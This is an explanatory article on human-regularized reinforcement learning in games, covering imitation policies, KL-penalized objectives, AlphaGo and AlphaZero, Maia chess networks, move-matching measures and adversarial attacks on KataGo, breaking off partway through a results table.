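# Human-regularized reinforcement learning in games, and how much humanlike play survives it

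## What humanlike play is and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts it so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. In a game, the reward is usually the result. Human-regularized reinforcement learning also penalizes the program for departing from a model of how people play, built from records of human games.

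Researchers have applied the idea to chess, Go, the video game StarCraft II, Diplomacy (a board game in which seven players make and break alliances) and Hanabi (a card game in which everyone is on the same team). Some teams used human games mainly as a head start toward a stronger program, while others wanted a program that people could understand, learn from or play alongside. Both kinds of project raise the question of how much human behavior is left in an agent that starts from it and is then trained hard to win.

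### Policies, imitation and self-play

An agent's policy gives the probability that it will choose each possible action in each situation. The usual way to teach an agent to play like humans is to train an imitation policy. A neural network receives a position from a recorded game and assigns a probability to every legal move, and training raises the probability of the move the human played. Papers also call this supervised learning or behavioral cloning.

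Imitation policies tend to play worse than the people they copy, at least when those people are strong players. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a well-studied family of chess networks trained on online games, with one network for each band of player ratings. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the network for players rated 1900 to 1999 plays clearly below that group's average except in very fast games. This is probably because strong players look ahead, while the network chooses its moves without searching.

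In self-play, an agent improves by playing copies or earlier versions of itself, so it needs no human games. An agent trained from scratch starts with random weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and learns entirely through self-play. AlphaZero is the best-known example. Such agents usually learn a policy and a value estimate, Q(a), which is the expected result of taking action a now and playing on from there. On a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, a value of 0.55 indicates a slightly favorable position.

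The standard measure of the distance between an agent's policy and the human policy is the KL divergence. It is the sum, over all actions, of the agent's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability to the human one. The sum is zero when the two policies are identical. If people split evenly between two moves and the agent always plays one of them, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. The divergence increases much more when an agent often plays a move people almost never choose than when it drops a common human move.

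### Where human data can enter

There are six places where human games can shape an agent, and one agent may use several of them.

- *The starting weights.* Self-play begins from the imitation policy instead of random numbers. Nothing then holds the agent there. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, found that a Diplomacy agent that began this way still moved away from human play as training went on.
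- *A penalty during training.* Every update weighs reward against distance from an anchor policy, which is an imitation policy that stays fixed throughout.
- *A reward for following human strategies.* The agent earns extra points when its play follows a plan from a recorded human game.
- *The prior used in search.* Monte Carlo tree search looks ahead and spends most of its effort on moves that a policy suggests. If that policy imitates people, the search starts from human moves and leaves them only when the value estimates give it reason to.
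- *The list of candidate moves.* A Diplomacy player often has too many options to enumerate, so the agents of Jacob and colleagues considered at most 30 per player, sampled from an imitation policy. They could not choose anything off the list, however good it was.
- *The model of the other players.* The agent trains with an imitation policy in the other seats and learns a best response to it. Human data then determines what the agent expects of others, and only indirectly how it plays itself.

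The last of these has a known weakness. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* that the agent may find odd actions that happen to make the imitation policy respond well but would only confuse a real person. To address this, they combined the human model with a penalty.

### The penalized objective

At a given position, a human-regularized agent looks for the policy that maximizes

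expected value − lambda × KL(policy, anchor)

where expected value is the average of Q(a) under the agent's own probabilities, and lambda is the weight on the penalty. Jacob and colleagues built their Diplomacy search, piKL, on this objective. (The same penalty is common in language-model training, where the anchor goes by the name of reference model.) The best policy has a simple form, which Hu and colleagues state outright:

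policy(a) is proportional to anchor(a) × exp(Q(a) / lambda)

The formula's policy gives each action a probability equal to its right-hand side divided by Z, the sum of the right-hand sides over all actions. Substituting the formula into the objective turns the objective into lambda × ln Z minus lambda times the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the formula's policy. The agent's choice of policy doesn't affect Z, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which means the agent plays exactly the formula's policy.

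The formula multiplies the human probability of each move by a factor that grows exponentially with the move's value. Lambda sets how fast the factor grows. Suppose people choose among three moves in some position, and the move they play least often is the best.

| Move | Human probability | Value | Policy at lambda 1 | Policy at lambda 0.1 | Policy at lambda 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 69% | 58% | 0.3% |
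| B | 0.29 | 0.55 | 30% | 40% | 16% |
| C | 0.01 | 0.60 | 1% | 2% | 83% |

At lambda 0.1 the agent still plays recognizably like a person, with some probability shifted from A to B. At 0.01 it plays C most of the time, which one person in a hundred would choose. A is the most probable move until lambda falls to about 0.057, then B is until about 0.015, and C is below that. So the same small change in lambda can change an agent's preferred move in some positions but not others.

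If the anchor gives a move probability zero, the product is zero at every lambda above zero, and the agent never plays the move even if it wins immediately. Neural networks rarely output an exact zero, so in practice the anchor rarely rules a move out completely. A move to which the anchor gives one chance in a million can still become as likely as a near-certain human move if its value is higher by about 14 times lambda. At lambda 0.01 that is an advantage of 0.14, which a winning move will often have. A candidate list, however, makes very unlikely moves impossible by leaving them out.

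The lambda reported in a paper is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. Doubling lambda and every value together leaves the policy unchanged, so a lambda of 0.1 may keep the agent close to the anchor in one game and let it move far away in another. The formula takes the value estimates as given, but they keep changing during training because they depend on how the agent and everyone else will play later. The agent may also reach positions that are rare in human games, where the anchor is a poor guide to what a person would do.

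### Playing against people and playing with them

Whether an agent needs human data at all depends on the kind of game. In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or Go, self-play has a well-defined target, an equilibrium, which is a set of policies where no player can gain by changing policy alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) explain in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that if self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium, and that in these games every equilibrium policy guarantees its player the best result that can be guaranteed against any opponent. In a balanced game, that means not losing on average. The guarantee holds whichever equilibrium the agent finds, and whether or not the opponent has ever seen similar play.

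That guarantee does not hold in cooperative games. These may have many equilibria that work equally well when everyone follows the same one but fail when players follow different ones. A convention is a group's choice of one such equilibrium, such as driving on the left or on the right. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained groups of ten simulated drivers by self-play in 20 separate runs. Some groups settled on the left and others on the right, and a driver moved to a group with the other convention scored badly. In their signaling game, a speaker had 20 symbols to name three landmarks, which allows at least 6,840 incompatible languages. Agents understood the partners they had trained with but not agents trained separately.

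More computing power does not help here. Bakhtin and colleagues observe that an agent that learned from scratch in a game with free communication would almost certainly not end up speaking English, however long it trained. Even a small amount of human data can help considerably. In the driving game, 20 observed actions, two from each driver, were enough for self-play to settle on the local side of the road, although an imitation policy trained on so few examples could not drive well.

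Training on samples of behavior can also help agents find a better convention, not just choose among equally good ones. In another of Lerer and Peysakhovich's games, two agents could gather plants safely or hunt a stag together for a much larger reward. Hunting alone earned nothing, so self-play never discovered joint hunting, but agents that also trained on samples of hunters' behavior often did.

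Self-play is safe when a game has two players and their interests are opposed. In chess, which meets both conditions, an agent can abandon human play without becoming weaker, though people find its play harder to follow. Diplomacy is formally zero-sum, since only one player can win outright, but it has seven players, and hardly anyone gets far without help. In a game with human partners, an agent's strength depends partly on how well it fits in with them.

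### Measures of humanlike play

The most common measure is move-matching accuracy. Testers take positions from human games that the program has not trained on and count how often its most probable move is the one the human played. In chess they usually discard the first ten plies (a ply is one move by one side), which many players know by heart, and positions where the player had under 30 seconds left. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.1% on 884,049 such positions for the imitation model Maia-3, against a previous best of 55.9%.

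A score of 57% is high compared with those of other chess programs. On their own test positions, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured 33 to 41% for versions of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and up to 46% for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero that learned from self-play. Maia, the best imitation policy in that test, reached almost 53%, about seven points above Leela's best score. Leela matched nearly half of the human moves without ever having seen a human game, partly because many positions have one obviously good move, such as recapturing a piece. An agent's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy of both kinds of program on the same positions.

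Move-matching scores are comparable only when models are tested on the same positions. *Allie*, the imitation model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), matched 55.7% of human moves overall but 74% of castling moves and 87% of pawn promotions. Human moves also became more predictable as games went on, so a test set with more endgames would have given the same model a higher score.

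Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, put the ceiling on move-matching accuracy in amateur chess "far below 100%", because even the same player does not always make the same choice in the same position. Players of different strength also choose differently, so a single model without information about skill cannot match them all. Nobody knows exactly how high the ceiling is, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining 43% is a failure of the models.

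Accuracy doesn't measure how closely a model matches the probabilities of human moves, as the three-move position above shows. If people play A 70% of the time, a perfect copy of human play has A as its most probable move and scores 70%. A program that plays A every time gets the same score, and so does the regularized agent at lambda 0.1, although it has already moved away from the human probabilities. *UniMaia* (2026) also reports expected accuracy, the probability that a model gives to the human's actual move. This measure would rank the program that always plays A, at 70%, above the perfect copy, which would average 57%.

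Cross-entropy, which handles this case correctly, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that a policy gives to the human's move. Lower is better, and on average no policy can beat the true human probabilities. In the example, the perfect copy scores 0.65, the agent at lambda 0.1 scores 0.69 and the agent at lambda 0.01 scores 4.7, while the program that always plays A scores infinity the first time somebody plays B. Some papers report perplexity, which is the exponential of cross-entropy. Perplexity can also show a difference between real models that accuracy barely shows. When Tang and colleagues compared Maia with its successor Maia-2, accuracy hardly changed (51.3% against 51.5%), but perplexity fell from 5.45 to 4.53.

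In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) measure style by comparing the overall distribution of board changes in a champion's games with the distribution in a model's, rather than by matching single moves. They tuned Maia-2 to imitate 16 chess champions and then added search. Accuracy fell from 45.5% to 26.3%, but the distance between the distributions also fell, from 0.141 to 0.101, which means the model moved closer to the champions on their measure. They take this as a sign that accuracy misses style, but concede that search and data compression may have smoothed the distributions. The second explanation is plausible because their method reduces every board change to a grid of 225 cells, which may be too coarse to separate a champion's move from a different one in the same position.

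Expert judgement can pick up things that no formula covers, but impressions are imprecise. Many commentators described AlphaZero's chess as more human than that of earlier engines. Leela's scores support this, since they were more humanlike than Stockfish's, but they were still far from Maia's. It also matters what the experts were asked. In a study by Bakhtin and colleagues, three expert Diplomacy players looked at anonymized games and said which agent was strongest and which they would most like to cooperate with, but neither answer measures how humanlike an agent's play was.

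The most direct test is to have the agent play with people and record its score. Such games are slow and expensive, so the samples are small. In the Diplomacy tournament that Bakhtin and colleagues organized, each agent played 50 games, and the standard error on its average score was 3 or 4 percentage points, compared with an average player's score of about 14%. These scores also measure compatibility with people rather than resemblance to them, because an agent can do well by predicting human behavior accurately and then responding to it in a way no human would.

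None of these measures shows what an agent is trying to do. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the strongest Leela version they tested and the Maia network for 1900-rated players picked the same move in 63% of positions, although Leela was trained to win and Maia to predict human moves. Averages can also hide rare departures. An agent that departs from its anchor on one move in fifty loses at most two percentage points of accuracy, even if those moves decide the game.

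## AlphaGo and AlphaZero: the same games learned with and without human data

Between 2015 and 2017, the AI laboratory DeepMind built a series of increasingly strong Go programs that relied less and less on human games. It trained the first to predict human moves before having it play against itself, and trained the last without any human games. Comparing them is the closest thing to an experiment on what human data adds, although the programs also differed in other ways.

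In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They score by surrounding territory and capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Like chess, Go is a zero-sum game.

### AlphaGo: imitation first, then self-play

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the original AlphaGo, which the team built in four stages. They first trained an imitation policy, a 13-layer network that predicted human moves. The training data came from about 30 million positions in 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server, played by strong players (ranked 6 to 9 dan there). The network predicted the human move correctly in 57.0% of positions it had not trained on, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group.

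The 57.0% figure comes from a slow variant that averaged its predictions over the eight rotations and reflections of the board. The network AlphaGo used scored 55.4%. When both networks played without search, the slow variant won 69% of games. With search it won only 5%, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of about 5, so the search evaluated far fewer positions.

In the second stage, the team copied the imitation policy and improved the copy by self-play. The copy played 1.28 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which took one day on 50 graphics processors. The update made every move the copy had played in a game more likely if it won and less likely if it lost. The update did not reward agreement with people, so human data influenced this stage only through the starting weights.

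The refined policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation policy it started from. Without searching, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% against Pachi. Silver and colleagues give no move-matching score for the refined policy, so it is unknown how far it had drifted from human play.

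The third stage was a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. There were too few human games to train it well. A value network trained on KGS games memorized the results, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore generated 30 million self-play games and used a single position from each. On this data the two errors were nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. The imitation policy chose the moves leading up to each position, apart from one random move, and the refined policy played the game out from there. So the value network was trained mostly on positions that humanlike play leads to, but it learned who wins when a stronger player continues from them.

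The last stage was Monte Carlo tree search. At each step of a simulated continuation, the search follows the move with the highest total of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average evaluation of the move so far, P(a) is its prior probability under some policy, N is the number of simulations that have reached the position, n(a) is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the prior favors, and it shrinks as the search tries them. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

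AlphaGo played better with the imitation policy as its prior than with the refined policy, even though the refined policy was much the better player. Silver and colleagues wrote that this was "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one. A prior that puts nearly all its weight on one move gives the search little to compare. The refined policy was still useful for evaluation, because a value network trained on its games worked better than one based on the imitation policy's play.

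AlphaGo's strength depended heavily on the quality of its human model. When the team replaced the imitation network with a simpler policy based on local patterns, AlphaGo's rating fell from 2,890 to 2,077 Elo. (A player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.) The simpler policy had probably learned from human games too, so the comparison doesn't show how AlphaGo would play without any human data.

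### Move 37

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5 games to 0 in October 2015, although Fan won two of five informal games played with less thinking time. A later version, which DeepMind calls AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4 games to 1 in March 2016.

Move 37 from the second match became famous. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, recall that it completely surprised both Lee and the commentators, and that people still discuss it as an example of knowledge only a machine had. AlphaGo Lee worked much like its predecessor, so its search presumably also started from an imitation policy, yet it chose a move that hardly any person would have played.

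This can happen because the search formula gives an untried move a bonus that grows with the square root of the number of simulations. If the imitation policy gives a move a probability of 1 in 10,000 and c is 5, as it was against Fan Hui, the bonus is 0.05 after 10,000 simulations and 0.5 after a million, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). The search eventually tries the move, and if the continuations look good, a high Q(a) keeps bringing the search back to it. The human prior determines where the search looks first, but it has less influence the longer the search runs, much as if lambda were falling.

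### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

The next program did without human games altogether. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced in 2017, starts from random weights. Its designers gave it the rules, a scoring method, the shape of the board and the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. One network outputs both a set of move probabilities, p, and an estimate of the result, v. Training repeats four steps:

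1. In each position of a self-play game, a tree search runs 1,600 simulations, guided by p and v. This takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. These usually make a much stronger policy than p, because the search has looked ahead.
3. The program chooses its move from π and continues until the game ends. The result, z, is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
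4. An update moves p closer to π and v closer to z.

The quantity that the update reduces is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's, and the third discourages large weights. The c in the third term is unrelated to the constant in the search formula. An imitation policy learns from the same kind of cross-entropy term, with the human's move in place of π. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learns by imitation, but it imitates its own search.

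The improved network made the next round of searches stronger, and those searches provided better targets. As a safeguard, a new network took over the self-play games only after it had won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one. To find unfamiliar moves without human games to suggest them, the program sampled the first 30 moves of each game in proportion to π instead of always playing the most probable move, and it mixed random noise into the prior at the start of every search.

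The imitation policy in the original AlphaGo may have been a good search prior more because it suggested a broad range of moves than because those moves were human. The policy refined by reinforcement learning made a poor prior, probably because it had narrowed to one move. AlphaGo Zero's network learns to copy how the search distributed its visits across moves, including second and third choices, and it makes an excellent prior without human game data.

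### The comparison with a human-trained network

To see what self-play had changed, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to predict human moves in the KGS games. They then tested both networks on professional games from another collection, GoKifu.

| Network | Learned from | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks, 3 days | KGS amateur games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
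| 20 blocks, 3 days | Self-play | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| 40 blocks, 40 days | Self-play | 51.3% | 0.180 |

A block is a group of layers, so the last network, with 40 blocks, was twice as deep as the other two. When both 20-block networks used search, the self-play version was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting from random moves.

The team concluded that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". The accuracy figures only weakly support this. A network that had never seen a human game picked the professional's move in nearly half of positions, only 5.3 percentage points behind a network trained to predict those moves. In chess, the gap between Maia and the best version of Leela was similar, at about seven points.

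The real distance from human play may have been larger. The human-trained network had learned from amateur games, and it matched 60.4% of moves in held-out KGS games, about six percentage points more than in professional games. A network trained on professional games might have matched more than 54.3% of professional moves. The figures also cover only the networks' first choices without search, while the program that won the matches used search. Nobody reported how often that program's moves matched those of professionals.

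The 51.3% may mean that longer self-play brought the program back toward professional moves, or only that a deeper network predicts better. The team trained no human-data network of that size, so the 54.3% comes from a network of a different size and the two figures are not directly comparable. But the program did not drift steadily away from professional play as it got stronger, since the 40-block version was both stronger and closer to the professionals.

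The last column shows that the self-play network predicted game results more accurately. (A sentence in the preprint states the reverse, but its own table gives the errors shown above.) The comparison was not quite fair, because the team had given the value part of the human-trained network's training only a hundredth of the usual weight to keep it from memorizing results.

Accuracy at predicting human moves was also a very poor guide to playing strength. The original AlphaGo's imitation network matched 55.4% of KGS moves and AlphaGo Zero's 40-block network matched 51.3% of professional moves, but without search the first was rated 1,517 and the second 3,055. The test sets and network designs differ, but these differences can't plausibly account for a gap of about 1,500 points.

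### How much stronger, and why

| Program | Use of human games | Elo | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Imitation policy, then self-play | 3,144 | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee | Imitation policy, then self-play | 3,739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master | Starting weights | 4,858 | 60–0 against top professionals online |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 blocks) | None | 5,185 | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

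After three days of training, the smaller AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Seoul match. It ran on 4 of Google's machine-learning chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

The 100–0 result is poor evidence that human data had been holding the program back, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older design. Silver and colleagues tested the two main design changes separately by training four networks on the same self-play games. Using a residual network, in which each block adds a correction to its input, added more than 600 Elo. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. Together, these gains come close to the 1,446-point difference between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero.

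AlphaGo Master is a better comparison. It had the same architecture, learning algorithm and type of search as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from a policy trained to imitate human play. It also kept the older programs' handcrafted inputs and rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end. AlphaGo Zero was 327 Elo points stronger, which implies winning about 87% of games, close to its 89–11 score against Master. It is unknown how much of this gap was due to the human starting weights, since the inputs and rollouts also differed.

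Starting from human data can't have limited playing strength much. Master began as a predictor of human moves and went on to win 60 games in a row against the best human players. It was 1,119 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had also started from human games. The experiment does establish that human data was unnecessary in Go, because a program that started without it became stronger than every version that had used it. Before 2017, it was far from obvious that self-play could achieve this in days.

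### What AlphaGo Zero rediscovered

AlphaGo Zero went through stages that a Go teacher would recognize. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed a grasp of influence, territory, and life and death (whether a surrounded group can survive). By 70 hours, it was playing balanced games with several fights at once.

It also found many joseki, the standard corner sequences of professional play. Silver and colleagues give a timeline of when five of them first occurred, but in a run of 4.9 million games a sequence may appear without being played often. Their record of what the program played most often is more informative. At ten hours, this was a weak corner move. At 47 hours, it was a corner invasion that is also common among professionals. Later the program switched to a variation of that invasion that professionals had not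 known.

Ladders are among the first things human Go players learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. A ladder is a chase across the board in which the fleeing player has only one way to escape at each step, and the outcome often depends on a stone in the opposite corner. Beginners probably pick up ladders sooner because they learn the pattern as a rule and can follow it in a straight line, while the network had to connect distant parts of the board through layers that each combine only neighboring points. The 2016 version of AlphaGo avoided this problem because its inputs included the result of a ladder search.

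### Openings and concepts in chess

AlphaZero applies nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew 72.

Twelve chess openings each appear more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games. AlphaZero discovered all of them and played each frequently at some point in its training. It also played another 1,200 games against Stockfish from these openings, winning 290 and losing 24. AlphaZero's discovery of all 12 is good evidence that popular human openings are sound. It is weaker evidence of humanlike play, because a program that tries many openings will come across the popular ones, and AlphaZero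 may have dropped some of them later.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether human chess concepts could be found inside the network. For each concept, such as how freely the pieces can move or whether there is a threat of checkmate, the team, which included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, fitted a linear formula to the activity in one layer. They then checked how well the formula predicted the concept in new positions. As controls, they fitted the same formulas to the raw board and to random numbers.

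Many concepts showed up clearly, and a second training run gave similar results. By the tenth of the network's 20 layers, the formula explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. Many concepts became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. After 128,000 steps, AlphaZero's piece values were close to those in chess textbooks. Material (the pieces each side has left) began to influence its evaluations before king safety and mobility did. Kramnik, who saw sample games before these measurements, described much the same order.

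Finding human concepts in a program trained without human data is striking, but the method has limits, which McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. Even when a formula predicts a concept, the network may be using something else that usually accompanies it. Some concepts, especially those involving pawns, hardly showed up. The method also searches only for human concepts, so it cannot find any others the network may use.

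AlphaZero's chess openings became less varied during training, while human openings became more varied over time. This variety can be measured by entropy, which is higher when choices are more spread out. In recorded games from before 1800, White nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn, and the entropy of the first move was 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century it had risen to 1.87 bits, equivalent to an even choice among between three and four moves. AlphaZero started at 4.32 bits, an even choice among all 20 legal moves, and fell to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to about seven or eight moves. Deliberate randomness in its self-play games accounts for part of that remaining variety.

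McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times with different random seeds, and the runs favored different replies to the Ruy Lopez. After White's third move in this opening, Black's main choices are to bring out a knight (the Berlin Defense) or to challenge White's bishop with a pawn. Two runs gave the Berlin probabilities of 92.8% and 88.9%. The other two gave it 5.5% and 7.7%, and gave the pawn move 89.2% and 85.8%. Opening theory considers the two replies about equally good.

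Two training runs of the same program can choose different moves almost every time in a common position. If people mostly played a particular pawn move there, a run that chose it would look very human and one that didn't would look very inhuman, purely by chance. This difference does no harm in chess, unlike in games that depend on conventions.

### How different from human play?

Descriptions of these programs tend to stress either the moves that no human would have found or how much of what people already knew a program learned without a teacher. Schut and colleagues have the most direct evidence for the first view. They searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that were present in its own games but missing from human ones, and kept those that another AI system could learn to use. They then showed four top grandmasters chess positions that illustrated these concepts.

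After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters found more of its choices than before. In one position, most players would keep attacking on the kingside, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the queenside. The study compared only four players before and after, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. Even so, the result suggests that AlphaZero's play drew on chess knowledge the grandmasters lacked, and that they could learn at least some of it.

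The grandmasters' comments also help reconcile the two views. The grandmasters understood and appreciated the plans, which often combined familiar ideas in ways that break the usual principles. Schut and colleagues suspect that people have habitual assumptions about which ideas matter in which kinds of position, and that AlphaZero lacks them. If so, AlphaZero uses largely the same concepts as humans but applies them in different situations.

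Obvious moves account for much of the agreement between the programs and human players, and where several moves are equally good, the program's choice is partly luck. Meaningful differences from human play are most likely where human theory was wrong or in positions players had never explored. Most of AlphaGo Zero's and AlphaZero's moves can reasonably be called convergent with human play, but their advantage over people must come from the other moves.

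### Losing to bad players

The programs also have weaknesses very unlike human ones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, which had learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

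The team's first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games, but only against KataGo without search. After the team blocked that trick, a second adversary used a more effective one. It got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond until the whole group was lost. This adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, a setting the team judged much stronger than the best human players, and 72% when KataGo used ten million simulations per move.

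The adversaries are so bad at Go that amateurs beat them, yet human experts can copy the ring strategy without a computer's help and consistently beat several superhuman programs with it. AlphaZero's method is vulnerable too. Wang and colleagues cite a separate attack on a replica of AlphaZero. The attack won 90% of games when the replica did not search and 65% when it ran 800 simulations.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of the attack. But *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new adversaries that still beat KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024. One used a different kind of attack, which led KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones. It won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move, but fewer when KataGo searched longer. A human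 expert could reproduce these attacks too.

KataGo evidently has not reached the equilibrium at which no opponent could exploit it. These positions rarely came up in its self-play games, and it plays them badly even though it beats professionals. Move-matching tests would probably miss this weakness, because the adversary steers toward positions that seldom arise when two people are both trying to play well. These attacks do not show whether a program held close to human play would be safer.

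### Human play as a moving target

Any measure of humanlike play also depends on when the humans were playing. Chess players now routinely prepare with engines, so recent human games contain ideas that came from programs. It is less clear how far top players have adopted AlphaZero's ideas in particular. Schut and colleagues cite González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta (2022) as raising this question and describe that work as preliminary. The study by Schut and colleagues shows that grandmasters can learn such ideas from examples, but it does not measure how many have adopted them in tournament play.

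If professionals have started to play more like the programs, a self-play network will match more moves in recent games than in older ones, even though the network hasn't changed. An imitation policy trained on recent games will also pick up some of what self-play discovered, which makes it harder to distinguish learning with human data from learning without it. The comparison on the GoKifu games largely avoids this problem because those games were played before anyone outside DeepMind could have studied AlphaGo Zero. Repeating the test on today's professional games would require separating the program's own similarity to human play from the similarity that arose because professionals changed how they play.

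## Chess and Go programs that search close to human play

AlphaGo's search started from human moves, but its designers tuned it to win. The same kind of search, with few simulations and a heavy weight on the human prior, can make an imitation policy stronger and slightly better at predicting what people play.

### Imitating players of a given rating

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia by training networks with AlphaZero's design on human games instead of self-play. Maia has nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each learned from 12 million games on Lichess, an online chess site.

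Each network best predicts the moves of players rated close to its own band. The 1100 network does best on players rated 1200, matching 50.8% of their moves, and the 1900 network on players rated 1900, matching 52.9%. By contrast, when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg weakened Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it could look, the weaker versions were no better at predicting weak players, and the deepest-searching versions best predicted players of almost every level.

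A network trained to imitate human players can end up stronger or weaker than they are. Its most probable move is roughly the most common choice among thousands of players, so it leaves out mistakes that only a few of them would make. Jacob and colleagues note that the weakest Maia networks seem to play better than the people they imitate when they always choose their most probable move. But the networks improve much more slowly than the players they imitate as ratings rise, and the network trained on 1900-rated players is hundreds of Elo points weaker than they are. Go networks trained on the games of top players had likewise reached only a middling expert level on online servers.

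These networks probably lack strong players' habit of looking ahead. A network that picks its move in a single pass can learn some of this as patterns, but it will sometimes miss a tactic. One such miss can lose a game while barely changing move-matching accuracy.

### How search penalizes leaving the prior

Jacob and colleagues searched with AlphaGo's formula, Q(a) + c_puct × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)), where c_puct is the usual name for the constant c. P(a) is now the imitation policy's probability for the move, and Q(a) comes from a value estimate also trained on human games.

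The formula contains no KL divergence. But Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) proved in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* that a search that follows it approximately solves a penalized problem. Let K be the number of legal moves, and define

s(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (K + N)

lambda = c_puct × √N / (K + N)

Here s(a) is roughly the share of simulations that went to move a. The second term of the selection formula then equals lambda × P(a) / s(a), which is large when a move has had few visits relative to its prior. Grill and colleagues showed that each new simulation goes to the move whose extra visit would most quickly raise

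Σ s(a) Q(a) − lambda × KL(P, s)

The visit shares therefore approach the policy that maximizes this quantity, which is

policy(a) = lambda × P(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This is nearly the penalized objective from the first section, but with the KL divergence taken from the prior to the policy instead of the reverse. This direction heavily penalizes dropping a move people often play. In the earlier three-move example, the exponential formula at lambda 0.01 gave the most popular move, A, only 0.3% probability. The search formula gives A 7%, B 6% and C 87%.

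At a very high c_puct, the penalty dominates and the search reproduces the imitation policy. Near zero, the prior hardly matters and the search picks whichever move has the highest estimated value. Lambda also shrinks as the search gets longer, roughly in proportion to 1/√N. In a chess position with 30 legal moves and c_puct at 2, it is about 0.18 after 50 simulations and 0.002 after a million. (Jacob and colleagues print lambda as growing with √N, but the derivation by Grill and colleagues shows that it shrinks.)

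The penalty applies at every position in the search tree, including those where the opponent is to move, so the opponent's simulated replies are also roughly human.

### Fifty simulations on top of an imitation policy

Jacob and colleagues added 50 simulations per move to three of the published Maia networks. For Go, they trained a 20-block network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016. The table gives move-matching accuracy in percent, with a standard error of about 0.1 or less.

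| Network | No search | c_puct 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
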